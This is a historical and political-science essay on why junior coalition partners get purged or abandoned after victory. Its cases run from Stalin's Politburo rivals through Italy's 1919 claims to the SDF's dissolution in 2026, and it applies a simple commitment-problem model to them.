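Stalin's colleagues in the Politburo knew him well, which complicates the common explanation that they underestimated him. He was obscure in the wider party. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* quotes Khrushchev telling a party congress in 1956 that 99 percent of those present had known very little about Stalin before 1924. Lenin had also warned Stalin's colleagues about him. In notes dictated in the winter of 1922–23, Lenin recommended removing Stalin as General Secretary, the post that ran the party's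 administration. The historian Pierre Broué describes how Zinoviev told senior delegates in May 1924 that Lenin's fears had proved groundless, and how he and Kamenev proposed keeping Stalin in the job.

Zinoviev had been less complacent in private, writing to Kamenev in the summer of 1923 that their partnership was really a dictatorship by Stalin and that Lenin had been right. The leaders then gave Zinoviev, Trotsky and Bukharin seats on the Orgburo, the committee that supervised appointments, but the three rarely attended.

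Stalin's allies probably misjudged how much they could lose. In the 1920s, a defeated leader lost his posts and perhaps his party membership, and could often return after a humiliating apology. Zinoviev and Kamenev were back in the party by the summer of 1928. Nobody had executed a former Politburo member before 1936, so Bukharin had little reason in 1925 to think he was risking his life.

The policy disagreements were genuine. Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky believed in the NEP and would have had good reason to oppose Zinoviev and Kamenev even without Stalin. But policy is a poor guide to Stalin's own choice of partners, because in 1928 he adopted rapid industrialisation himself and pursued it far more brutally than the defeated opposition had proposed. Rees (2004), in *The Nature of Stalin's Dictatorship*, still regards policy as part of what held Stalin's last coalition together. That coalition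 included economic planners who wanted faster growth, army leaders who wanted more industry for defence, and the political police.

### Who controlled the appointments

Many historians explain Stalin's victories mainly by his control of the party Secretariat. The Secretariat assigned officials to local party organisations, and those officials influenced the choice of delegates to party congresses. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which in turn elected the Politburo. Over a few years, whoever controlled the assignments could therefore change the body he was supposed to answer to. Rees points out that Lenin had used similar methods before Stalin, in 1921–22, to limit the number of Trotsky's supporters at congresses.

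Harris (2017), in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, uses party archives to dispute this explanation. The party had grown from about 20,000 members in February 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s, and the Secretariat could barely keep up. According to its own records, it assigned people "completely blindly". Harris finds very little evidence that Stalin chose officials for their personal loyalty, and argues that local secretaries had their own reasons to oppose Trotsky. Their organisations were already short of competent people and full of feuds, and the secretaries expected elections to make matters worse.

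Harris counts Oleg Khlevniuk, a leading archival historian of Stalin's rule, among the many scholars who still treat Stalin's ambition and his control of the party machine as central. The two positions are closer than they look, because a local secretary who had never met Stalin might still vote with the man whose office could protect him, promote him or move him to Siberia. The archival evidence that weakens the claim that Stalin planted personal followers everywhere is still consistent with his control of jobs winning him votes.

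Events in Leningrad support this reading. Its delegates backed Zinoviev almost unanimously in December 1925, when he ran the party there. The Central Committee then sent a team to Leningrad and replaced the local leaders, and within weeks the city's party organization was on Stalin's side. Zinoviev's supporters were evidently no more loyal to him than other delegates were to Stalin.

### Whether joining was a reasonable gamble

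Joining a likely future attacker can still be the best choice, as in Polborn and Polborn's model. They note that few observers in 1924 would have picked Stalin as the strongest man in the Politburo. Zinoviev's choice to side with Stalin in 1923 is therefore defensible, because Trotsky had the army and the greater reputation, and Zinoviev could reasonably expect to be the senior partner in an alliance against Trotsky.

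It is harder to defend how thoroughly Zinoviev then weakened Trotsky, whose help he needed in 1926. Stalin understood the danger, or at least spoke as if he did. He told the December 1925 congress that he had refused to punish Trotsky more severely because cutting off one head would lead to cutting off another, until the party had nobody left.

Bukharin had less excuse for siding with Stalin, because he had watched Trotsky's fall. But in 1925 the alternative was to help people who wanted to abandon his policies. He made a worse mistake in 1927, when he supported expelling the opposition, whose votes he sought the next summer.

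The losers also had nowhere else to go, unlike Seleucus, who had found refuge with Ptolemy. The Bolsheviks had suppressed the other parties and, in 1921, banned organised factions within their own. Levitsky and Way (2022) note in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* that Trotsky pledged loyalty to the ruling group even after it had excluded him. He and other dissidents feared that an open split would help the Soviet Union's foreign enemies, and they could not bring themselves to found a rival party.

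Stalin's later partners were subordinates who owed him their careers, which protected some of them but by no means all. Rees traced the 36 people other than Stalin who were full or candidate members of the Politburo between June 1924 and October 1952. Stalin's government executed 14 of them, two killed themselves, and a Soviet agent murdered Trotsky. Twelve outlived Stalin. Of the 14 executed, only Zinoviev, Kamenev, Bukharin and Rykov had ever been Stalin's equals in the leadership. Rees thinks the few whom Stalin apparently never threatened, such as Voroshilov and Khrushchev, were those he did not regard as challengers. This may be right, but the same explanation could be given for anyone who survived.

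### How revolutionary coalitions lose their moderates

The coalition that begins a revolution is usually much broader than a party committee. Its members can agree that a ruler must go without agreeing on what should follow, and their leaders have good reason to stay vague about the future while they still need everybody. Moderates are especially useful at this stage because they can reassure army officers, civil servants and foreign governments, and they often know how to run a ministry.

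Much of that usefulness disappears with the old regime. Once the old army has dissolved, nobody needs to persuade its generals to stay neutral. Levitsky and Way describe how revolutionaries then build new armies and police forces, often from scratch, and staff them with their own people. A moderate may hold the title of minister or president while somebody else recruits the soldiers and police.

Administrative skill offers some protection from a purge. *Purging to transform the post-colonial state* traces the careers of 674 high-ranking Egyptian officials after army officers overthrew the king in 1952. Very senior officials and those with ties to the king were most likely to lose their jobs, while experienced bureaucrats and university graduates were more likely to stay. However, these officials had not helped to seize power, so they had less of a claim to share it than a coalition partner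 would.

**Russia, 1917–18.** When the Bolsheviks took power in October 1917, they had almost no presence outside the large cities. The Socialist Revolutionaries had the peasants' support, and their left wing broke away to back the new government. In December the Left Socialist Revolutionaries took several ministries, including agriculture and justice. They gave the Bolsheviks a better claim to speak for the countryside, and in January they supported closing the elected Constituent Assembly, where their former party held the most seats.

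The Left Socialist Revolutionaries resigned from the government in March 1918 to protest the peace treaty with Germany, and then opposed the seizure of peasants' grain. On 6 July, two of their members killed the German ambassador, hoping to restart the war, and their fighters briefly detained the head of the political police. Latvian troops loyal to the Bolsheviks crushed the revolt the next day. The Bolsheviks shot 13 of those involved and drove the party out of the soviets, the councils through which they governed. The party's best-known leader, Maria Spiridonova, spent most of the rest of her life in prison or exile until Stalin's police shot her in 1941.

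The Left Socialist Revolutionaries left the government by choice, used force first and were more radical than Lenin about the war, so this is not a simple case of a victor discarding a helper. But they had given up their ministries while the Bolsheviks controlled most of the reliable troops, so they had little chance of winning once they fought.

**Iran, 1979–83.** Clerics, liberals, bazaar merchants and several left-wing groups combined to overthrow the shah. Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, made Mehdi Bazargan prime minister in February 1979, a few days before the old regime collapsed. Bazargan was a devout engineer who had once run the nationalised oil industry, and Iranian generals and American diplomats found him easier to talk to than the clerics.

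Bazargan soon found that he had little power. Local revolutionary committees arrested people without asking him, revolutionary courts executed the shah's officials, and the new Revolutionary Guards answered to Khomeini. In November, students seized the American embassy and Khomeini supported them. Bazargan resigned two days later. He kept a seat in parliament until 1984 and died of natural causes in 1995.

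Abolhassan Bani-Sadr won the presidency in January 1980 with about three-quarters of the vote. He commanded the armed forces and tried to use the regular army as a base against the clerics and the Revolutionary Guards. But the clerical party controlled parliament, which voted in June 1981 to remove him. Khomeini then dismissed him, and Bani-Sadr fled to France.

The Tudeh, Iran's pro-Soviet communist party, had sided with the clerics against both men because it thought the liberals were too friendly to the United States. By 1983 the liberals were powerless, Moscow was arming Iraq in its war with Iran, and the Tudeh had little left to offer Khomeini. The government arrested its leaders that February and banned the party in May. It later executed members of the party's secret military network, and more Tudeh prisoners died in the mass executions of 1988. The Tudeh was hardly moderate, and its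 position was closer to Bukharin's in 1928, because it had helped to remove the people who might have objected to its suppression.

**France, 1793–94.** In June 1793, armed Parisians surrounded the Convention, the national assembly, and forced it to arrest the leading Girondins, relatively moderate republicans. Robespierre and his allies sent the radical followers of Hébert to the guillotine the following March and Danton's more lenient group in April. On 26 July 1794, Robespierre told the Convention that there were more traitors but refused to name them. Deputies with little in common except fear had him arrested the next day, and he was executed the day after. Stalin, by contrast, attacked a small, named group each time in the 1920s, which let everyone else hope they were safe.

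### Nicaragua's nine commanders

The Sandinistas split into three rival factions a few years before they overthrew Nicaragua's Somoza dictatorship in July 1979. They reunited in March 1979 under a nine-member directorate with three seats for each faction. All nine members were still there when the Sandinistas lost the 1990 election, and Levitsky and Way list Nicaragua among the revolutions that had no purges.

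The factions had divided control of the armed forces as well as the seats. Humberto Ortega, from the largest faction, commanded the army, and Tomás Borge, from another, ran the interior ministry, which had its own police and troops. Trying to remove either man's faction could have started a civil war while the American-backed Contra rebels were attacking the country. In Russia and Iran, the partners who lost had ministries or votes but no comparable share of the new armed forces.

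Two of the Sandinistas' moderate allies, the businessman Alfonso Robelo and the newspaper publisher Violeta Chamorro, sat on the five-member junta that formally governed Nicaragua. Both resigned in April 1980 as the Sandinistas tightened their control. But the Catholic Church, private business and opposition parties survived, and Chamorro stayed in the country and won the presidency in 1990.

### How often victors purge their partners

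Levitsky and Way compiled the most systematic list of revolutionary regimes. They began with 355 autocracies since 1900 and kept those in which a movement from outside the state seized power and tried to transform society. They also checked 219 autocratic leaders who lasted less than a year. This gave them 20 regimes, of which 71 percent survived at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of other autocracies.

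They argue that such regimes last partly because they provoke wars. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war, and fear of defeat discouraged leading members from defecting. War also gave the new rulers an excuse and the means to destroy rivals, as the Bolsheviks did with the other socialist parties. A new enemy may therefore hold a ruling group together without making its weaker allies safer.

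Levitsky and Way also say that purges of the ruling elite are less common than people believe, and they name Cuba, Mozambique, Nicaragua and Vietnam as revolutions without any. This depends on what counts as a purge. In 1959 Fidel Castro pushed out Cuba's first revolutionary president, Manuel Urrutia, and imprisoned Huber Matos, a rebel commander who had objected to communist influence. Matos served 20 years. Levitsky and Way set out to explain how long regimes last, and they do not report a rate of purges for all 20 regimes.

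Their definition would also make such a rate hard to interpret, because it excludes uprisings that left the state and society largely intact, such as the one in the Philippines in 1986. These are the cases in which moderates are most likely to have prevailed. Rebel victories would make a larger sample. *When Rebels Win* (Thaler 2026) reports that rebels won nearly a quarter of all civil wars since 1945.

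The best counts of what happened to individual coalition members come from military coups. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, followed 289 members of 32 ruling groups that took power in coups between 1948 and 2000. They counted members as purged only if the leader expelled them from the ruling group and they also lost all their other powerful posts. By this standard, leaders purged 31 of the 289, or 11 percent.

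| Members of the ruling group | Number | Purged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and security figures who led the coup | 82 | 14 | 17.1% |
| Other military and security figures | 114 | 4 | 3.5% |
| Civilians who led the coup | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| Other civilians | 84 | 12 | 14.3% |

Among military and security figures, those who had done most to bring the leader to power were about five times as likely to be purged as the rest. Goldring and Matthews suggest that these allies had shown they could overthrow a government and had the strongest claim to share power in the new one. Leaders were more reluctant to purge other officers, whose help they needed against outside threats, than to purge civilians who had no part in the coup.

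The 11 percent figure probably understates the danger. Several of these groups lasted only a few days or weeks, which left little time to purge anyone. The strict definition also leaves out people like Babrak Karmal, whom his Afghan colleagues sent to Prague as ambassador in 1978 to get him out of the way. *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, an earlier study of 16 ruling groups by Goldring and Matthews, found a rate of 15.9 percent. Neither sample was random, and coup coalitions are smaller and more military than revolutionary ones.

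A minor role in a coup could even be an advantage. After the Iraqi coup of 1968, President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr removed the two generals who had led it with him. Saddam Hussein, whose part in the coup had been small, encouraged al-Bakr to suspect one of them and kept his own position. In 1979 he forced al-Bakr to resign and became president.

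## Why promises to junior partners fail after victory, and Italy's claims in 1919

Lepidus lent his partners seven legions, and after winning, they took the provinces they had agreed to leave him. They need not have planned this when they made the deal. *Rationalist explanations for war* shows that commitment problems can arise even between states that understand each other perfectly and whose aims never change. Fearon and Powell were explaining wars between rivals, but their reasoning also helps predict how much of a promise an ally will keep.

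### The largest promise a victor will keep

Suppose that the spoils are worth 1 and the senior partner has promised the junior partner a share q. If the senior partner pays, it keeps 1 − q. If it refuses, the junior partner still ends up with w, which is whatever it can hold by itself or obtain elsewhere, and the quarrel destroys value k that the senior partner would otherwise have had. The senior partner is then left with 1 − w − k. If it cares only about its own share, it pays only when

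q ≤ w + k

The table applies this to a promise of 0.30.

| | During the war | After victory |
|---|---|---|
| What the junior partner gets after a breach (w) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| What a breach costs the senior partner (k) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Largest credible promise (w + k) | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Senior partner's share if it pays 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Senior partner's share if it refuses | 0.65 | 0.90 |

During the war the senior partner would lose 0.05 by breaking the promise, so the promise is credible. After victory it would gain 0.20 by breaking it, and no promise above 0.10 remains credible. Instead of refusing outright, the senior partner can offer 0.08, which the junior partner will probably accept because the alternative is 0.05. Victors may therefore keep part of a promise and drop the rest.

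Powell derives the same kind of limit for a state whose power is growing. The most it can credibly promise is the total future benefit minus what it could secure by force. In the example, the senior partner can secure 1 − w − k, so it can credibly promise the junior partner at most w + k.

A junior partner that foresees this will treat the promise of 0.30 as worth 0.10 at most. If it would lose 0.15 by fighting, it stays out of the war, and the senior partner goes without an ally to which it would willingly have given 0.30. Verbal reassurance helps little because even a hostile rising power has an incentive to call its intentions benign, as Weisiger (2013) points out in *Logics of War*.

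### Why victory lowers both numbers

The need for troops is the most obvious part of k. While the enemy is still fighting, an ally that goes home can make the senior partner lose the war, but after the surrender its departure may do no harm. The risk of defection also raises both w and k, but only while the enemy is still in the war and can reward a deserter, which adds to w, and use the deserter's army, which adds to k.

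Reputation can keep k up after victory if the senior partner expects to need allies again and those allies are watching. But a victor can usually find an excuse for breaking a promise, such as an unmet condition, vague wording or the junior partner's poor performance in the war. If the excuse is plausible, the victor's reputation suffers little.

Future trade also adds to k, but only if the junior partner can do without that trade for a while. Fearon notes that the weaker side also has a commitment problem. Its bargaining power would not fall if it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. A junior partner that depends on its ally for coal and loans can threaten to break with it after the war, but both know that the junior partner would suffer more.

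### Getting paid before the enemy surrenders

The junior partner's simplest precaution is to demand part of its share in advance. In the example, it could ask for 0.20 before the victory, in a form that its ally can't take back, and accept a promise for the remaining 0.10. But the senior partner has a reason to refuse, because the junior partner might take the 0.20 and leave.

A junior partner can also occupy the territory it wants during the war, as Ptolemy did in Coele-Syria. This raises w, because the senior partner would have to drive it out. It can also leave the war early, while the enemy can still offer it something, but it then gives up its claim to the spoils. Allies often try to prevent this by promising not to make a separate peace.

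Keeping an army intact helps with all of these. But an ally that holds back its troops makes victory less likely, and its partners may later say it did not earn its share.

The strong partner can also make its promises more believable by becoming weaker. Fearon suggests that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength, and interprets the old European custom of letting rivals make matching gains as an example. Fan (2023), in *Elite Persistence, Power Struggles, and Coalition Dynamics*, models a power struggle in which players can destroy ("burn") some of their own power to make a commitment credible.

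This can be bad for the weak, as the game in which A has strength 3, B has 4 and C has 5 illustrates. B refused to join C against A because C would have eliminated B next. If C first cuts its strength to 4, it can no longer eliminate B, so B and C remove A and each get half the prize. A can prevent this by cutting its own strength to 1 beforehand. C then has half of the total strength, gets half the prize in peace and has nothing to gain by removing A. A survives, but its share falls from 25 to 10 percent.

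Fan similarly finds that, in general, the weak survive but power becomes more concentrated. Fan also finds that the ruling group's hold loosens when the weak are productive or there is an external threat, but not when there are outside arbitrators.

### Italy's bargain of April 1915

Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it stayed neutral in August 1914 on the grounds that the alliance was defensive and Austria-Hungary had declared war. Both sides then competed for its favour. In March 1915 Austria-Hungary agreed to discuss giving up some border territory in return for Italian neutrality.

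Italy wanted the land at once, but Vienna wanted to hand it over only after the war. According to *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years, Italy had every reason to expect that Austria-Hungary would take back whatever it ceded at the first good opportunity. *Italy and Austria*, a newspaper summary of the Italian government's account, reports that Germany offered to guarantee the transfer after the war. This guarantee offered little protection, since a victorious Germany would no longer have needed Italy's neutrality either.

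Britain, France and Russia offered Italy far more than Austria-Hungary had, but they could not hand over most of it in advance because it was enemy land that they did not control. Italy had been unwilling to trust Austria-Hungary's promise to hand over land later, yet it now accepted a bigger promise of the same kind. Its negotiators did ask for safeguards, including a ban on a separate peace, a minimum Russian effort against Austria-Hungary and help from the British and French fleets, but these protected Italy only until victory.

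The table compares the main terms of the secret *Treaty of London* (1915) with the eventual outcome.

| Promised to Italy in April 1915 | What Italy had by the mid-1920s |
|---|---|
| Trentino, South Tyrol, Trieste and Istria | All of them |
| Much of Dalmatia and many of its islands | The town of Zara and a few islands |
| Valona in Albania and the nearby island of Saseno | Saseno |
| The Dodecanese islands, which Italy already occupied | Full sovereignty |
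| A "just share" of the coast near Adalia if the allies partitioned Turkey | Nothing |
| "Equitable compensation" if Britain and France took German colonies in Africa | Jubaland in East Africa and a change to Libya's border |
| A loan of at least £50 million | The loan, followed by others |

The promises to Italy grew during the war. When Italy learned that Britain and France had agreed to divide Ottoman lands, it demanded an equal share, and in 1917 they promised it a large zone in southern Anatolia. The agreement depended on Russia's consent, which Russia never gave, so Britain and France could say after the war that it did not bind them. France lost its British guarantee in 1919 through a similar condition.

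### Wilson, Fiume and the walkout

Stefano Marcuzzi argues in *London, Treaty of (1915)* (2019), an article in the First World War encyclopedia *1914-1918-online*, that Britain and France were happy to reduce their promises to Italy in order to limit its power in the Mediterranean. Wilson made this easier because the United States had not signed the treaty and he wanted borders to follow nationality. Giving Italy Istria and the promised part of Dalmatia would have put about 1.1 million Slovenes and Croats under Italian rule. Serbia was also joining with its Slav neighbours to form Yugoslavia, which claimed the same coast.

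Italy made matters worse by also demanding Fiume, a port with a large Italian population that the treaty had assigned to Croatia. Wilson objected that Italian control of Fiume would cut off Yugoslavia, Hungary and other countries from the sea. The Spectator (1919) asked how Wilson could then refuse to give Danzig, a mostly German port, to Poland.

By late April the Italians had scaled down their claims and now wanted only Fiume, most of the promised islands, and a League of Nations mandate over two Dalmatian towns, Zara and Sebenico. Wilson, Lloyd George and the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, met without them on 23 April. According to the minutes, the U.S. State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Held at President Wilson's House* (1919), Italy would itself breach the treaty if it insisted on Fiume. But if it gave up Fiume, Britain and France would have to support its claim to Dalmatia,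 and Wilson would not sign a peace on those terms. The three leaders agreed that a split between the United States and its two main partners would be most deplorable.

This suggests adding a term to the simple condition, because keeping a promise can mean offending another partner as well as giving up the share. If c is the loss from offending that partner, the promise survives only when q + c is at most w + k. For Britain and France in 1919, c was the loss from a quarrel with the United States, to which they owed large debts and on which Europe relied for food. In 1915 they had badly needed Italy, and the United States was neutral.

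Wilson published a statement of his position that evening. In *Orlando's Statement* (1919), the Italian prime minister, Vittorio Orlando, complained that Wilson had appealed directly to the peoples concerned while the Italians were still discussing a British compromise. Orlando left Paris on 24 April.

The walkout showed that Italy could no longer do its partners much harm. Lloyd George had already remarked that it would be hard to press Italy's claim to German reparations if no Italians were there. On 5 May, 11 days after leaving, the delegation announced its return, as *Italian delegates announce return to Paris peace conference* (2009) recounts, although it had won no concessions.

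Italy's departure may have helped Japan more than it helped Italy. On 30 April Wilson gave way to Japan's demand for Germany's former rights in the Chinese province of Shandong, partly because Japan was threatening not to sign the treaty. With Italy gone, losing another major power would have been more damaging to the conference. Japanese troops also held the territory, and China, which had joined the winning side in 1917, had no way to remove them.

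Occupation secured territory less consistently for Italy. Its armistice with Austria-Hungary let it occupy the land the Treaty of London had promised, and it kept Trentino, South Tyrol, Trieste and Istria. But Italian troops were also in Dalmatia, Albania and southern Turkey. Malaria and an insurgency drove them out of Valona in 1920, and they left Turkey after Turkish nationalists began to win. Under the Treaty of Rapallo in November 1920, Italy gave up its claim to nearly all of Dalmatia. Fiume, which the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio had seized with a private force in 1919, became a free state, which Italy annexed in 1924.

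Nationality doesn't explain the outcome very well either. Wilson let Italy have South Tyrol, with about 230,000 German speakers, partly because he hoped Italy would then give up its claim to Fiume. The Germans of South Tyrol were on the defeated side, whereas the Slavs of Dalmatia were joining a state led by Serbia, one of the victors. It was easier for the conference to give Italy land taken from a defeated enemy than land that another ally wanted.

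### Whether the victory was mutilated

Many Italians called the result a "mutilated victory", and the fascists exploited their anger. The phrase comes from a poem D'Annunzio published on 24 October 1918, before the war ended, in which he wrote that Italy's victory would *not* be mutilated.

The historian Brian Sullivan, in 1914-1918-online's *Vittoria Mutilata* (2017), considers the complaint false. Italy completed its unification, and Austria-Hungary, the great power that had threatened it for decades, ceased to exist. The peace treaties also barred Austria from uniting with Germany and granted Italy 36 million tons of German coal. Sullivan blames the quarrel largely on excessive demands and clumsy diplomacy. Still, Italy had lost 680,000 lives, and its people reasonably expected something in return.

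Di Scala (2009), in *Legends, Lies, and Historiography*, thinks historians have judged Italy more harshly than its allies. Italy's casualties were comparable, allowing for its later entry into the war, and its army kept large Austrian forces away from other fronts. Di Scala also argues that Wilson gave in to Britain and France on their main demands, then stood firm against Italy because it was the only ally he could defeat. This fits the promise condition well. But Di Scala calls the Italian case for the treaty lands plus Fiume illogical and easy to rebut.

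Much of this disagreement is about the point of comparison. Italy was clearly better off than in 1914, but it did not get everything the treaty promised. Its complaint was strongest over Dalmatia and the colonies and weakest over Fiume, which nobody had promised it. Dalmatia also mattered less than it had in 1915, when Foreign Minister Sidney Sonnino wanted the coast as protection against Austria-Hungary or a Slav state backed by Russia. By 1919 Austria-Hungary was gone and Russia was in civil war.

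Italy's record in the war gave its partners an excuse for not keeping their promises. It had promised to fight all their enemies with all its resources, but did not declare war on Germany until August 1916. The delay was probably not the deciding reason, because Britain and France already knew about it when they promised Italy more in 1917.

### The Arab leaders and Montenegro

In October 1915, Sir Henry McMahon, the British high commissioner in Egypt, promised Hussein, the ruler of Mecca, that Britain would support Arab independence. The promise excluded some coastal districts of Syria and anywhere Britain could not act without harming French interests. Hussein began a revolt against the Ottomans in June 1916, a month after Britain and France secretly agreed to divide much of the same region into zones.

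Hussein's son Faisal governed Damascus from October 1918 and argued the Arab case in Paris. He had his own army, but he depended on British money and on British troops to keep the French out. Britain wanted good relations with France more than it wanted Faisal in Syria, and withdrew its troops in late 1919. The French defeated Faisal's forces in July 1920 and expelled him.

Faisal became useful to the British again almost immediately. An expensive revolt in Iraq that summer convinced them that they needed an Arab ruler there, and they made him king in 1921. They gave Transjordan to his brother Abdullah. The family gained two thrones, but most of the Arabs to whom Britain had promised independence came under British or French control. Hussein rejected this settlement, and Britain did not help him when Ibn Saud, a rival Arabian ruler, took his kingdom in 1924–25.

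Montenegro had even less to bargain with. MacMillan's *Paris 1919* puts its military dead at 3,000, a heavy loss for so small a country. The Treaty of London had mentioned it as a possible recipient of Albanian land, and Wilson's peace programme, the Fourteen Points of January 1918, called for its restoration. But its army had surrendered in January 1916 after its king asked Austria-Hungary for peace, which damaged his standing with the allies. By the time of the conference, the union with Serbia had taken place.

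The conference reserved a seat for Montenegro but left it empty. Some Montenegrins wanted union with Serbia and others took up arms against it, so the great powers could say they were waiting for the situation to become clear. France broke off relations with the exiled government in December 1920, and Britain and the United States soon did the same. Italy had helped Montenegrins resist the union while Italy and Yugoslavia were quarrelling over the Adriatic, but stopped supporting them after signing the Treaty of Rapallo.

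## Local auxiliaries left behind when a war ends

Faisal lost Syria but gained Iraq because the British soon had another use for him. The local people who fight, guide and interpret for a foreign army rarely get a second chance. A great power recruits these auxiliaries for their languages, local knowledge and numbers, which it needs only while it is fighting there. An interpreter who knows which villages along a road are hostile can help a patrol in Helmand, but is of almost no use to the same soldiers once they are home. When the senior partner leaves, what it would lose by breaking its word (k in the earlier condition for a credible promise) falls to nearly zero.

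What the auxiliary can secure without help (w) also falls, often below its pre-war level. People who stayed neutral may be able to live quietly under the new rulers, but the rulers see those who served the foreigners as traitors, and neighbours usually know who served.

Auxiliaries need higher pay to join when they are less likely to be evacuated. As a rough illustration, suppose that being left behind would be as bad for an auxiliary as losing 50 in pay. If the chance of evacuation is 80 percent, the expected loss is 10, and the job is worth taking if it pays more than 10. If the chance is only 30 percent, it has to pay more than 35. But some people may be in danger from the enemy whether or not they serve. Serving adds little to their risk, so they may join even with no hope of evacuation.

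### Three withdrawals

| | Recruited | Got out | Killed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harkis, Algeria, 1962 | 200,000 to 250,000 over the whole war | About 90,000 by the end of 1963, including families | 10,000 to 150,000 |
| Hmong, Laos, 1975 | 30,000 to 40,000 at the peak | About 2,500 by air in May 1975, and more than 100,000 later through Thailand | No reliable count, with some claims of 100,000 or more |
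| Afghans, 2021 | Perhaps 300,000 civilians who worked with the American mission over 20 years | About 124,000 people of all kinds in the airlift, but only about 3,000 of the visa applicants | From 218 killed to nearly 500 killed or missing, mostly former soldiers and officials |

The Harkis were Algerian Muslims who served as auxiliaries of the French army against the National Liberation Front between 1954 and 1962. The Évian Accords of March 1962, which ended the war, promised that nobody would suffer for having taken sides. France treated the auxiliaries as future Algerian citizens, disarmed them and sent them home. It also restricted their transfer to France, and in May it threatened to punish officers who brought their men over without permission.

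Some officers did so anyway. Éduscol's *La reconnaissance de la souffrance des harkis par la République française*, a teaching guide from the French education ministry, estimates that 90,000 people, mostly Harkis and their families, took refuge in France between June 1962 and the end of 1963. About 43,000 of them lived in camps with poor sanitation.

Evans, in *Reprisal Violence and the Harkis in French Algeria, 1962*, gives a range of 10,000 to 150,000 auxiliaries killed. At the extremes, this would be 4 percent or 75 percent of everyone recruited. The highest figures go back to a French official who suggested 1,000 to 2,000 deaths per district, or 72,000 to 144,000 across Algeria's 72 districts. This is a weak basis for a national total because the violence varied widely from place to place. Ageron (1994), in *Le drame des harkis en 1962*, questioned both the word "genocide" and the charge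 of "cowardly abandonment". The second charge is harder to dismiss because the French government restricted the auxiliaries' escape, whatever the death toll.

**The Hmong** are a people of the mountains of Laos. From 1961 the CIA armed and paid a Hmong force under the officer Vang Pao, which fought the North Vietnamese army and rescued downed American pilots. Estimates of the number of Hmong soldiers killed during the war range from about 10,000 to more than 30,000. American bombing in Laos ended in 1973, and the communists took control two years later.

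In May 1975 a few transport planes flew Vang Pao and about 2,500 others out of the base at Long Tieng, leaving thousands at the airfield. Many of them walked to the Mekong River and crossed into Thailand. The Hmong therefore mostly evacuated themselves, and the United States resettled them afterwards. Others stayed in the mountains and kept fighting, which is one reason the later death toll is so uncertain. Deaths from reprisals are hard to separate from deaths in battle, from hunger or in the river.

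The Afghans who worked with Western forces included interpreters, drivers, guards and soldiers in units that foreign governments paid directly. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that 300,000 Afghan civilians had worked with the American mission. In July 2021 American officials said that about 18,000 applications were pending for the special visa for such people, not counting their families. The Association of Wartime Allies, an advocacy group, later estimated that there were 81,000 applicants when Kabul fell and that 78,000 of them were left behind. The people who escaped were often those who could reach an airport gate, so the size of the airlift is a poor guide to how many partners it rescued.

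The Taliban announced an amnesty, but UN investigators recorded 218 killings of former officials and soldiers by June 2023, and the *New York Times* found nearly 500 people killed or missing in the first six months of Taliban rule. Both counts surely miss cases, and few of the victims were interpreters. But both numbers are small compared with the roughly 300,000 members of the former security forces, so the worst estimates for the Harkis are not a good forecast for every abandoned ally.

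### The Syrian Kurds after the caliphate

The United States began working with Kurdish fighters in Syria in 2014, when it airdropped weapons to them in Kobani, a town besieged by Islamic State (IS). IS, a jihadist group, held a large territory in Syria and Iraq that it called a caliphate. In 2015 the Americans encouraged the Kurds to join Arab fighters in the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF). AFP's *The Syrian Democratic Forces, an Arab-Kurd alliance backed then dropped by US* (2026) puts the force at about 100,000 fighters at its peak. The Washington Institute's *After the SDF* describes a "temporary partnership" for which Washington provided training and more than $1 billion.

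The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) captured the last territory held by the Islamic State (IS) in Syria in March 2019, after losing many thousands of fighters. That October, American troops moved aside for a Turkish attack on the SDF, which Turkey regarded as part of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a group that had fought the Turkish state for decades. This was the closest the United States came to abandoning the SDF straight after the victory. But it soon decided to keep some troops in Syria and resumed joint operations with the SDF, partly because IS still had fighters in hiding and the SDF was guarding thousands of IS prisoners.

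The partnership therefore lasted almost seven years after the victory, until the Americans found a replacement in Ahmed al-Sharaa's government. Rebels led by al-Sharaa had overthrown the Assad regime in December 2024, and his government joined the coalition against IS in late 2025. In March 2025 the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, had agreed to merge the force into the new state, but the two sides missed their end-of-year deadline. Hubbard and Gall (2026) report in *U.S. Pivot in Syria Leaves an Old Ally in the Lurch* that al-Sharaa complained that the Kurds kept adding demands and would not leave Arab-majority areas. Kurdish leaders wanted security guarantees first, because of sectarian killings elsewhere in Syria.

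In January 2026 government troops captured most of the SDF's territory, and many of its Arab members changed sides. The Kurds asked the United States to intervene. On 20 January the US envoy, Tom Barrack, published a statement in response to the situation. Yetkin Report's *Barrack Declares SDF’s Mission Over, Easing Türkiye-U.S. Strains* (2026) reprints it in full. Barrack wrote that the SDF's original purpose as the main force against IS "has largely expired", since Damascus could now take over security and the prisons. He also argued that citizenship and cultural rights in the new state would be worth more to the Kurds than their wartime autonomy. President Trump said the same day that the Kurds had received money and oil and were "doing it for themselves more than they were doing this for us".

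Barrack's explanation is unusually frank and fits the promise condition. The United States needed the SDF less because another partner offered the same service. Supporting the SDF also meant offending Turkey and Damascus, much as supporting Italy in 1919 would have meant offending Wilson. The prisoners were also becoming less useful as leverage, because the American military had begun moving them to Iraq, with 150 in the first transfer. American forces completed their withdrawal from Syria on 16 April, according to *US-led coalition*, a briefing by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

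Abdi announced the SDF's dissolution on 25 August 2026. Sources told Oweis (2026), in *How pressure and months of stalling finally brought about the SDF’s dissolution*, that prolonged American pressure had made it futile to go on. The results for the Kurds were mixed. The region the SDF governed, once about a quarter of Syria, has lost its autonomy, but Al Abdo (2026), in *Kurds weigh hope and caution as Syria’s SDF dissolves and joins*, found that the handover had gone more smoothly than many expected and that some Kurds displaced by the Turkish offensive of 2018 were returning. People had also protested over rising prices after the government ended fuel subsidies.

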